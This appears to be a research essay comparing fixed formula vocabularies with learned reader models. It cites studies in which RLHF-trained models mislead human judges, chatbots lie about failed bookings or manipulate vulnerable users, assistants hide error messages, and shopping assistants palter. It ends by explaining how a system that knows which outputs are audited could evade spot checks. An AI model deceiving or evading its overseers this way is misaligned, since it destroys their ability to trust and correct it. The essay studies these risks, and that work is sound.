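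Balogh also used two collections of real text. ATOMIC contains crowd workers' descriptions of everyday events, and GLUCOSE contains explanations of events in short stories. His version of Schank's list, which had seven of the primitives, covered 9.9% of the ATOMIC events and 31.3% of the GLUCOSE events. In ATOMIC, the program's most common operations changed what someone wants, how they feel or what they are like. ATOMIC already sorts its descriptions under headings such as wants, reactions and attributes, and Balogh's software turned these headings into relations, so the program largely recovered the categories that people had used to organise the data.

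Balogh's main evidence that the operations are universal is that a library from one collection describes the other with less than one extra bit per event. His figures make this much less impressive, because the transferred libraries save almost nothing over the four general operations that the program started with. Describing ATOMIC takes 35.7 bits per event with either the GLUCOSE library or the general operations. Describing GLUCOSE takes 33.1 bits with the ATOMIC library and 33.6 with the general operations.

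The experiment therefore can't separate the influence of the subject from that of the mind, because its data are people's descriptions of what people do. Schank's primitives did miss most of what ordinary people wrote, which makes them another example of a human-chosen vocabulary that fits people badly. A better test would compress instrument readings, such as the temperatures of a thousand cooling objects, and check whether the resulting library includes the exponential, which it probably would. It is less clear that readings from any instrument would lead to "variance" rather than "mean square", because that choice seems to depend more on the training of the person who writes the list.

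### Twenty words from a thousand

Even without knowing how much of a vocabulary comes from the subject, we can limit how much its selection contains about people. Suppose the physicists choose 20 primitives from a catalogue of 1,000 that the system already has. The number of possible choices is

C(1000, 20) = 1000! / (20! × 980!) ≈ 3.4 × 10^41.

Someone could number all of these choices and identify the actual one by its number, which would take at most

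log₂ C(1000, 20) ≈ 138 bits.

That is fewer than twenty characters of ASCII text, and it includes everything the choice conveys about physics or people. If the physicists also give each primitive one of eight possible costs, they add 3 bits per primitive, for a total of 198 bits. The limit assumes that the catalogue would be the same for any readers. A catalogue compiled for these particular physicists would contain further information about them.

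Knowledge of the subject lowers the figure. If a system could use physics to predict 15 of the 20 primitives with certainty, specifying the other five from the remaining 985 candidates would take about 43 bits.

The number of bits in a choice limits only how many possibilities it can rule out, so a choice of a few bits can still be an important finding. Picking one of the eleven languages in the wudsy experiment takes at most 3.5 bits, but it took 1,596 people to find out which ones fit best. With a list of everybody, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. In the same way, 138 bits could pick out one detailed model of the readers from an enormous collection, if a system had such a collection.

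Suppose the physicists' list contains "mean square" and not "variance". A system that knows only mathematics would learn just which term the list uses. A system that also knew how universities teach could guess that its readers trained as electrical engineers, and then guess which textbooks they used and which errors they tend to overlook. These guesses contain far more information than the choice between two terms, which carries about one bit, but nearly all of the extra information comes from what the system already knew.

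The same is true of "and", "or" and "not". A system can't predict any mistakes from these three words alone. If it also assumes that people try short rules first, it can predict that someone who sees examples of "red or square but not both" will probably settle on a simpler rule for a while. The laboratory can leave this assumption out of the vocabulary, but a system rewarded for short formulas might guess it. The 138-bit limit is therefore most reassuring when the system knows very little about people, and even then the system might draw conclusions about its overseers from other things that people made.

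## How learned reader models are built and what they can predict

Some learned reader models contain very little information about people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that consists of five numbers fitted to the answers of 334 people.

To build a reader model, developers collect responses from readers, choose features that describe each output, and fit a predictor that estimates the response from those features. They then set the evaluator to favour outputs with a good predicted response.

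Readers can respond by answering questions about a formula or by picking the clearer of two. Researchers can also record where readers look, and *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) uses such recordings to evaluate automatic measures of readability. The type of response matters because a reader can find a formula clear and still misunderstand it.

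### A survey about formulas

Virgolin and colleagues asked questions that had correct answers. A program generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sine and cosine. Each respondent answered eight four-option multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

Four of the questions tested simulatability, which is whether a person can work out what a formula produces. One example asks for the value of

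(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top comes to 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other four questions tested decomposability, which is whether a person can make sense of a formula's parts. These asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) always has a value when x is between −1 and 1. It doesn't, because for half of that range the sine is negative and has no real square root.

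The researchers emailed research groups and departments at their own institutions and shared the survey on Reddit and Twitter. They received 334 responses containing 2,672 answers in about 35 days.

They described each formula by four counts:

- ℓ, its size, which is the number of variables, constants and operations
- n_o, the number of operations
- n_nao, the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines
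- n_naoc, the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another

They then pooled the answers for formulas with the same four counts and dropped every pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 pools. They rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1 and calculated each pool's readability by multiplying its share of correct answers by its average confidence. A pool with 80% correct answers and an average confidence of two-thirds would have a readability of 53%.

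Finally, they fitted a linear formula to the 73 pools:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc.

To test this method, they repeatedly left out one pool, fitted the formula to the other 72 and predicted the missing one. The predictions explained about 55% of the variation between pools, with more weight on unusual values, and the average error was 26%.

This is a decent result for four counts, but averaging ten or more answers per pool hides most of the differences between individuals. The researchers also had too few respondents to fit separate scores for experts and beginners. Because each person answered eight questions, many of the people in the held-out pool had probably contributed to other pools. The test therefore shows that the score works for new kinds of formula but doesn't establish that it works for new readers.

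### How the score reverses a ranking

The learned score can disagree sharply with a simple count of symbols. Compare sin(cos x) with x·x + 3x + 2.

| | sin(cos x) | x·x + 3x + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 9 |
| Operations | 2 | 4 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 2 | 0 |
| Non-arithmetic operations acting directly on another | 1 | 0 |
| Learned score | 66.2 | 75.3 |

A selector that minimizes size returns sin(cos x), while one that maximizes the learned score returns the polynomial. The gap between the two formulas' scores depends slightly on how one counts nested operations. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes the last feature as the length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations. If sin(cos x) counts as a chain of two, its score falls to 61.7 and the gap widens.

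A formula's score starts at 79.1 points and loses 0.2 for each variable or constant, 0.7 for each arithmetic operation and 4.1 for any other operation. It loses another 4.5 whenever one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on another. Except for this last penalty, the laboratory's physicists could have set the same kind of penalties by hand for a fixed vocabulary. But they would have had to guess that the penalty for a sine should be nearly six times the penalty for a plus sign.

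Some of the penalties have odd results. Adding one more number to a formula, along with its plus sign, lowers the score by 0.9 points, however long the formula already is. A formula with 14 arithmetic operations and 29 symbols therefore scores 66.3, just above sin(cos x), though most readers are unlikely to find it easier.

The score also gives a mixed result on the laboratory's cooling formulas. The version with the exponential, T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t), scores 72.1 and the version with cosh and sinh scores 66.2, so the learned score and the laboratory's point count both reject the obscure one. But

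T = 20 + (80 − 20)e^(−t/10)

scores only 71.2, despite showing the starting temperature. None of the four counts records this advantage, so fitting the prices to more answers wouldn't help. The model would need another feature.

The survey didn't include any exponentials either. The score penalizes an exponential as it does a sine, but physicists who use exponentials every day might well find them easier than the survey's respondents found sines.

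### Searching with the score

Virgolin and colleagues next used the score to look for formulas that fit data. Their method, genetic programming, starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones and makes new ones from those by swapping parts or changing single symbols. Each run had a population of 1,000 formulas and lasted 100 generations.

One version of the search minimized error and maximized the learned score, while the other minimized error and size. Each version kept its two goals separate instead of combining them into one number, and retained the formulas for which no other formula was at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. A run therefore produced a range of formulas, from accurate but complicated to simple but inaccurate.

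The researchers ran each version 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five artificial and eight real, with subjects such as house prices and the heating needs of buildings. Near the accurate end of the range, the version with the learned score had a significantly lower error on new data for nine datasets and no significant difference for the other four. On the heating data, its median error was 0.085, compared with 0.132 for the version that minimized size. The advantage was less consistent in the middle of the range, where minimizing size gave a significantly lower error on data about yachts.

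On the heating data, the more accurate formulas were also longer, with a median of 13 symbols instead of 8, so a lower error doesn't mean that the formulas are easier to read. The researchers suspect that the learned score helped the search by keeping the population varied. Four counts distinguish formulas of the same size, so more kinds of formula survive and the search is less likely to settle too early on a poor one.

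There is much less evidence that the learned score makes formulas more readable. The researchers looked at some of the formulas and found that those from the learned score were often slightly longer but usually had fewer non-arithmetic operations. They called these formulas "arguably more interpretable" but didn't ask a new group of readers to answer questions about them.

They also acknowledged that size is a simplistic measure and that the improvement might come just from counting non-arithmetic operations. If so, the laboratory could get much of the benefit without a survey by penalizing a sine more than a plus sign. A fairer comparison would test the learned penalties against penalties that experienced physicists chose by hand.

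### Learning what one reader prefers

The 2020 score is the same for everybody, but ML-PIE, the 2021 system, learns what one person finds readable while the search for formulas is running. It shows the user two formulas from the current population, and the user clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, scores each formula based on six counts, including the four from the survey.

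After each click, the program adjusts the weights to reduce

l × (score of the first formula − score of the second),

where l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if the user chose the second. Suppose the scores were 0.2 and 0.5 and the user chose the first. The result is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3, and to reduce it the program has to raise the first score relative to the second. Only the order of the scores matters, so the user never has to say how readable a formula is.

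Virgolin and colleagues tried this with 61 engineering students, using data on house prices and on credit approval. The students' networks ranked formulas fairly similarly. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the average for unrelated rankings, two networks differed by about 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed far more. All the networks started by imitating the 2020 score, which probably explains some of this agreement.

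The students then compared formulas from their own session with equally accurate ones from a search that used the 2020 score or minimized size, without knowing which were which. For simple formulas, the method hardly mattered. For more complicated ones, the students usually preferred those from their own session. The largest gain was 20%, compared with minimizing size on the house-price data. On the credit data, however, they preferred the formulas from minimizing size by about 7%.

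In 2024 Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested a more general version of ML-PIE in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* and got the opposite result. To let the network also learn about other things, such as decision trees, they replaced the six counts with a count of every symbol and three facts about the formula's shape, which came to 24 numbers for the house-price data. In another blind comparison, 42 students tended to prefer formulas from searches that had used the 2020 score or formula size over formulas that their own choices had helped produce.

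The students made only about 50 choices in each run, compared with about 100 in the 2021 study, and the network often predicted their next choice wrongly. Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the choices gave too little feedback for so many features. They also note that the students weren't experts in the subject and got no reward for taking part. The personalized formulas did better among students who had made more choices.

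Nadizar and colleagues also tried more detailed features that record the position of every symbol, which takes 315 numbers for the house-price data. The network could then learn more complicated preferences, but it needed far more answers than a student was likely to give.

These tests of features used simulated users, programs that chose between formulas by a fixed rule. One always preferred the smaller formula, another followed the 2020 score, and others added up randomly chosen penalties for the symbols. The full system also worked well with simulated users, including some that answered slowly for half of the run. But a simulated user that answers every five seconds makes about 120 choices in a ten-minute run, more than twice as many as the students made, and its choices are always consistent. Success with simulated users was therefore a poor guide to how the system would do with people.

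Both studies also measured preference, which is weaker evidence than the survey's right and wrong answers. The students in the 2021 study didn't know what the variables stood for and didn't have to work out what a formula meant. Their clicks recorded which formulas looked readable to them. A network trained on such clicks could learn to favour formulas that look simple but that most people misunderstand.

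### Reward models and simulated readers

Preference reward models apply the same idea to text. People compare two answers to a question, and a network learns to give a higher score, r, to the answer they prefer. In a common version, the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores.

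A reward model processes text directly and can use any pattern that helps predict people's choices, so nobody has to choose its features in advance. It could learn that readers like clear definitions, and just as easily that they like a confident tone. It predicts approval rather than comprehension, and readers can approve of answers that mislead them.

The laboratory could also use a language model as a simulated reader. It could describe a physicist who last studied statistics ten years ago, show the model a formula and ask what this physicist would think the formula does. This needs no new survey, and the laboratory can change the description of the reader as often as it likes.

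Developers could use the 2020 survey to check such predictions. They could give a language model the survey questions, ask which ones people would get wrong, and compare its predictions with the real answers. Being good at mathematics wouldn't be enough to predict people's mistakes. However, the survey data are public and a language model might have memorized them, so a convincing test would need new questions and new respondents.

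The AI models that LeGris and colleagues studied tended to make somewhat different mistakes from people on the same puzzles, which is some reason to expect errors from simulated readers. But those models were used to solve the puzzles, not to imitate people, so they might do better as simulated readers.

### How much a model can contain about its readers

The survey puts a limit on what the 2020 score could have learned from its respondents. Whether an answer is right takes one bit to record, and one of four confidence levels takes two. The 2,672 answers therefore contain at most

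2,672 × 3 = 8,016 bits.

The score retains far less information than this. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, which is plenty for a number like 3.4, so the five numbers take about 50 bits, fewer than the 138 bits that choosing twenty primitives from a thousand can take. The starting value of 79.1 is the same for every formula, so it can't affect a ranking, and the other four numbers take only about 40 bits. The researchers' choice of features also adds some information about people, since they had to think of counting nested operations before they could give that count a weight.

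Anyone can read the five numbers and see what raises or lowers the score, and the numbers don't change during a search. The researchers' program, *pyNSGP*, includes the finished score as an optional replacement for size. People who download it therefore get a fixed set of numbers, even though the score was learned.

A neural network can store much more information. The one that Nadizar and colleagues used for the house-price data has 24 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, and therefore 12,701 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 406,000 bits. But a student who chooses between two formulas 50 times provides at most 50 bits. Before the student begins, the program trains the network on 20 comparisons that the 2020 score has decided, which adds at most 20 bits. The network is harder to inspect than the 2020 score and changes throughout the search, yet it may contain hardly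 any more information about its reader than the score does.

A network's size limits how much information about people it can contain, and so does the amount of data about people it was trained on. A reward model with a million 16-bit weights has room for 16 million bits. If it started with random weights and was trained on 100,000 comparisons, people's choices could have given it at most 100,000 bits. In practice, developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Neither limit is low in that case, and the number of comparisons no longer indicates how much information about people the model contains.

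The number of bits also doesn't show what a model can predict. The 2020 score can predict roughly how adding a sine to a formula will affect the average respondent, and very little else. If someone rewrites the law of cooling with q and z in place of T and t, the score stays the same, although a physicist would probably take longer to recognize the law. The score also can't predict whether this physicist will skim the formula or overlook a wrong constant, because none of its four counts reflects recognition or attention. It is a human model only in the narrow sense that it predicts average success on one kind of mathematical question.

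A language model can at least try to answer such questions, since it accepts a description of a particular reader and a particular wording. If it were connected to the laboratory's evaluator, it could compare twenty ways of presenting the same formula and predict the physicist's reaction to each before the physicist saw any of them.

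## Can an output chosen for brevity still manipulate its reader?

A selector that predicts a physicist's reactions can choose the output most likely to win approval, even if it is wrong. The main safety advantage of a fixed vocabulary seems to be that a selector that only counts symbols can't do this. But short formulas can mislead people too, and stating the advantage precisely takes some work.

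### What it means to pass an audit

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs mass transit for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting evidence. If the AI has no model of people, these results are good evidence that it can design transit systems. If it does model people, the designs may look good partly because of what the AI knows about the people inspecting them. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the score mostly reflects skill at passing tests.

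Suppose the laboratory's system produces 1,000 formulas, of which 100 are sound, and a physicist audits them all. To the physicist, 80% of the sound formulas look sound, and so do 5% of the flawed ones. The physicist therefore passes 80 sound formulas and 45 flawed ones, and the chance that a passing formula is sound is

80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

Now suppose the system learns to make its flawed formulas more convincing.

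| Flawed formulas that look sound | Flawed formulas that pass | Chance that a passing formula is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 64% |
| 10% | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 180 | 31% |
| 80% | 720 | 10% |

When 80% of flawed formulas pass, the audit gives the laboratory no information, even though the physicist is just as careful as before. A formula that passes has a 10% chance of being sound, the same as one nobody has checked. Much of the damage happens early, since a rise from 5% to 10% is enough to make a passing formula more likely flawed than sound.

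Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as a rise in the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Some of this shared information is harmless. A system that understands only physics can predict many of the physicist's verdicts, because the physicist judges most formulas correctly. Information about the physicist's mistakes is harmful. An audit is independent if the system had no information about those mistakes when it produced the output.

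If a program predicted the audit perfectly and only removed the 875 formulas that the physicist was going to reject, 64% of the rest would be sound, and the real audit would then pass everything and add nothing. Perfect prediction alone therefore wouldn't bring the figure down to 10%. The figure falls when the system searches for convincing flawed formulas or learns to produce more of them. The size of the drop depends on how much easier it is to find convincing formulas than sound ones.

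### What training on approval did to human checks

Most developers train language models partly on human approval, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour and notes that models trained this way sometimes pander to users or give answers that are hard to check.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on audits. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew Python to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which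 were which.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, yet overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise, because the judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. If the laboratory's physicist had these judges' rates of false approval, and the example were otherwise unchanged, the chance that a passing formula is sound would fall from 23% to 16%.

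Wen and colleagues trained the program-writing model without a learned reader model. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, the model produced wrong programs that also passed tests the judges wrote themselves. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so the judges had to rely on testing. A fixed rule can therefore teach a system to mislead people if the rule resembles the way they check the system's output.

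Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs, and judges' approval of wrong outputs then rose much less. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding outputs that judges would accept, rather than from training itself. Both models were small even by the standards of 2024, and judges with more time might have caught more errors.

In most RLHF, the model has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which it does. Language models simulated users who talked to a chatbot as if to a therapist, and a short description of each user hinted at their character. The researchers made some of these users approve of answers that encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users approved of such answers,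 the chatbot learned to give them to those users while giving the others proper advice.

In another of their tests, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful chatbots.

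The researchers simulated these users and chose their weaknesses, so the experiments show what training can exploit but not how often real people would reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model without information about its individual judges can exploit only the mistakes that judges generally make. By this reasoning, Virgolin and colleagues' 2020 score, which is the same for everybody, gives a system less to exploit than a network fitted to one physicist's clicks.

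Later experiments used real people and found smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a system very similar to the laboratory's learned selector. They trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted change.

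With two open-weight models, this selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Giving the system information about the individual added less than half a point on average, so targeting looks less powerful than it did with simulated users.

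The inaccurate claims may have been a side effect. Replies with more factual claims persuaded people more, and instructing a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. So a selector can reduce accuracy by favoring replies with many claims, even if it doesn't favor false ones.

### Why approval rewards hidden errors

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of why this happens. A person sees only part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the result accordingly. For any way of behaving, the value it seems to have is

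apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

With enough feedback, training on approval finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If a different behaviour has the highest true value, the one that training finds looks better than it but is actually worse. The person must therefore overestimate the system more than they would under the truly best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the system gives up some real value to make its work look better. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

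In their examples, an assistant installs software and leaves a log for the user. The assistant can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the user tends to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong. If the user is instead too suspicious of a short log, the assistant learns to write a long one that proves the installation worked, even though the user would rather not read it.

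A rule that always returned the shortest log would prevent the padding. But it would also favour hiding the error, because leaving out a message makes the log shorter. The rule doesn't depend on the user, yet it would leave them as badly informed as if the assistant had learned to deceive them.

### The argument for a fixed vocabulary

The case that a fixed vocabulary avoids manipulation rests on three premises:

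1. An output manipulates its reader only if something selected it for its effect on the reader's judgement, by a route other than its merits.
2. The vocabulary's score doesn't respond to that effect.
3. Nothing else in the process responds to it.

The first premise follows from the laboratory's definition of manipulation, by which the shortest-log rule misleads the user without manipulating them. The distinction makes a practical difference once the user catches on. If they start checking for missing messages, the rule will keep leaving out the same ones, and the user will keep finding them. If developers instead retrain an assistant on the user's approval, the training will favor other ways of hiding the failure.

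The second premise is literally true. The law of cooling scores eight points regardless of whether the physicist likes it or has seen it before. But a score that doesn't depend on readers can still happen to favour what they wrongly trust.

### Does brevity win unearned trust?

Making a statement easier to take in can make people more likely to believe it, even when the change has nothing to do with whether it is true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh reported that people found "woes unite foes" more accurate than "woes unite enemies", apparently because it rhymes.

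It is unclear whether brevity makes readers trust a formula too much or too little. If short formulas are also easier to take in, physicists may believe them a little too readily, but these experiments didn't test formulas. Other evidence suggests the opposite. The most persuasive replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were full of claims, and earlier research cited by Wen and colleagues found that people approve of flawed answers that are wordy. A selector that favours brevity would avoid that particular mistake.

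Many physicists also trust short formulas because they treat simplicity as a sign of truth. This trust is partly justified. If each of the laboratory's thirty-one readings could be any of 60 whole degrees, there are 60^31, or about 2^183, possible series of readings. Fewer than 2^81 formulas can be written in 80 bits or less, and each produces one series. The chance that a random series matches at least one of them is therefore below one in 2^100. A short formula that fits the readings is almost certainly not a coincidence, even if it took a very long search to find.

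But this doesn't guarantee that the formula will keep working. If the room warms by a hundredth of a degree every minute, the cooling formula needs roughly an extra 0.01t, which adds four points to its length. Over the half hour, the extra term never exceeds 0.3 degrees. If the thermometer is only accurate to half a degree, both versions fit, and the selector returns the shorter one. Over a day, the missing term grows to more than 14 degrees. A physicist who sees the familiar law of cooling may well use it for the whole day, and nothing in the formula will show that a term is missing.

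Leaving something out can also help the reader. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to withhold information if the person makes more mistakes with all of it. A formula that includes every small correction might cause such mistakes. A points score, however, drops an important correction as readily as a harmless one when both are too small to show in the data.

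Like the laboratory's score, the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment were a fixed rule, and the resulting programs misled people. But the researchers had chosen those tests to imitate how people check programs, and the tests predicted the judges' ratings better than actual correctness did. The laboratory's score counts symbols, so it imitates a physicist's check only to the extent that the physicist judges formulas by length. An audit adds nothing to the selection if the physicist accepts every short formula that fits, but it adds a check that brevity can't provide if the physicist also tests the formula on a larger block or asks what it assumes about the room.

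The second premise also depends on how people set the penalties for each symbol. If the physicists penalize sines heavily because readers get questions about them wrong, the score favours formulas that readers understand. If they do so because colleagues more readily approve formulas without sines, the score favours formulas that colleagues approve of and reproduces the flaws in that approval. The list of penalties may be the same in both cases.

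### Rejected outputs and the people who revise the vocabulary

The third premise is the weakest, because the laboratory will change its vocabulary if it dislikes the results. If the thermometer software uses the mean square, the eight-symbol vocabulary correctly returns it. But if the physicist expected a variance and rejects the answer, the laboratory adds the eight new words. The selector then wrongly returns the variance, and the physicist accepts it.

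The system contained no information about the physicist, yet the physicist's mistaken expectation decided the output and kept the correct answer from being chosen. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this problem in *Thoughts on Human Models*. When developers reject a strange design and then debug the system that made it, they push the process towards designs they won't reject. The paper calls this outer-loop optimization, because the pressure comes from people who revise the system between runs. In-loop optimization happens inside the system, for example when a search uses a model of human approval to score its candidates.

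They reply that the outer-loop pressure is weaker and therefore less worrying, partly because it acts less often. It does act far less often. Each of Virgolin and colleagues' searches could use a score about 100,000 times, while a physicist who rejected one formula a week would need around 2,000 years to give as many verdicts. People who revise a vocabulary also have to notice a problem, discuss it and write something down, which gives them a chance to catch a bad reason for a change.

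A low number of verdicts is less reassuring when two answers are nearly tied. In the thermometer example, a single rejection replaced the right formula with a wrong one. A revision also affects every later output. So the reply is convincing about how much the outer loop can search for, but it doesn't show that any particular revision is harmless.

The effect of a revision depends on which flaws it changes. If the laboratory in the 1,000-formula audit revises the vocabulary so that the system stops producing some of the flawed formulas the physicist would have rejected, the same 80 sound formulas and 45 flawed ones still pass, and the chance that a passing formula is sound stays at 64%. If the revision instead replaces 100 of the flaws the physicist notices with flaws they don't notice, 145 flawed formulas pass and that chance drops to 36%. Both revisions seem successful to the physicist,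 because fewer formulas look wrong.

One remedy is for a second physicist to audit the results. This should be someone whose verdicts didn't influence the revisions. The second physicist might share the first one's expectations, especially if they trained together, but at least the laboratory wouldn't be judging the vocabulary by the same verdicts that shaped it.

### Biases that stay put and biases that adapt

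Suppose brevity wins some unearned trust, so that the physicist accepts 84% of sound formulas instead of 80% and 7% of flawed ones instead of 5%. The chance that an accepted formula is sound falls from 64% to 57%. This harm is real, but the laboratory can measure it by mixing formulas with known flaws into the physicist's pile and counting how many get through. If too many do, it can ask for a second opinion more often. The bias will probably be about the same next month if the readers, problems and vocabulary don't change.

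A bias that adapts to readers' mistakes doesn't allow this. If the laboratory teaches its physicists to distrust familiar-looking formulas and a reader model then learns from their new verdicts, selection will shift towards whatever they still overlook. The flawed formulas the laboratory planted last month will also give too favourable a result, because they don't contain the kinds of flaw the system has found since. The chatbot that switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them adapted in much the same way, although it was responding to a new filter rather than a warier user.

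Emmons and colleagues prove a related result about an assistant that withholds information. If the assistant follows a fixed policy, and the person knows that policy and how the world works, the person can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Withheld information leaves them less certain but not systematically wrong. The same holds if the policy changes between rounds, as long as the person knows the starting policy and the rule by which it changes.

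A physicist can learn a list of twenty primitives and their penalties well enough to reason that the selector always drops a term the data don't require, and then check for missing terms. A frozen neural network is equally fixed, but nobody can keep 12,701 weights in mind. If the network changed after every click, the physicist would also have to work out how their own clicks were changing it.

So a learned reader model doesn't always have an adaptive bias, and any bias in Virgolin and colleagues' 2020 score is constant. Developers can also look for constant biases in larger models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of how developers train and evaluate reasoning models, describes a benchmark that uses the same answer rewritten in different styles to test whether a reward model gives higher scores for length or formatting alone.

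Freezing a large reader model solves only part of the problem, because the model still contains whatever it learned about readers' mistakes. A search with 100,000 attempts can find formulas that exploit those mistakes even if the model learns nothing more. A list of penalties might favour a few mistakes by accident, but a model fitted to approval favours them because they helped predict the data, and it can include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

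### What a correctness checker prevents

The laboratory could depend less on the physicist by having a program check formulas first, although this wouldn't make the physicist's own review reliable again. Suppose the program receives 100 sound formulas and 900 flawed ones, and rejects 90% of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. The physicist then sees 100 sound formulas and 90 flawed ones. If 5% of the flawed ones look sound, the chance that a formula the physicist passes is sound is about 96%. If the system has learned to make 80% of them look sound, the chance is still about 58%, compared with about 12% without the program.

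This works only if the system can't also learn to get past the checker. The program that checks the cooling formulas against the readings would accept a polynomial that fits the readings but is wildly wrong between them. More thorough checks help, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing all of a problem's tests in the dataset (34 on average) instead of the two easiest. In mathematics, a checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting through. The reader still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement will also pass.

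*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants before and after training on user satisfaction. When an assistant had been told that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A checker with access to the product data could catch these claims, but it can't stop someone from misleading people with true statements.

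It would miss what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In their example, an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. They estimated how much each kind of misleading statement worsened people's purchases. After training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most harmful kind. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed, and empty but fluent phrases had no significant effect on what people bought. The exact figures deserve some caution because human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading in these ways.

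A learned reader model could mislead the physicist even if every formula it chose from were correct, by picking the one whose limits the physicist was least likely to ask about. A vocabulary score can't look for such a formula, but it will drop any limit that lowers the score, so the physicist may get the same misleading result. The laboratory can fix this by requiring every formula to include the range of times that the checker covered, with no score penalty for the added words. The law of cooling would then come with the words "tested from 0 to 30 minutes", and the physicist could see that nobody had tested it over a day.

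## What each design tells a system about its overseers

The words "tested from 0 to 30 minutes" are meant for a reader, so a system that has to attach them to every formula gets a small hint that someone reads its formulas and might use them beyond 30 minutes. The hint doesn't include who that person is or what they tend to overlook, so it helps to divide situational awareness into parts.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) places situational awareness on a spectrum from basic to advanced. For a system whose formulas people check, the relevant knowledge comes in four steps:

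- that anyone reads the outputs at all
- what kind of mind reads them
- which errors that mind misses
- when someone checks a given output, and who does it

A system can't do much if it knows only that it has readers. If it also knew that they learned physics from textbooks, it could choose notation that looks familiar to them, which might help them understand or make them less careful. To get a flaw past them, it would need to know either which flaws they miss or when they check.

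Suppose the laboratory checks one formula in ten, picked at random, and catches every flaw in those it checks. A system that returned 50 flawed formulas would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of escaping detection. If it could tell which formulas the laboratory was going to check, it could return sound ones for those and flawed ones for the rest, and the laboratory would never find a flaw.

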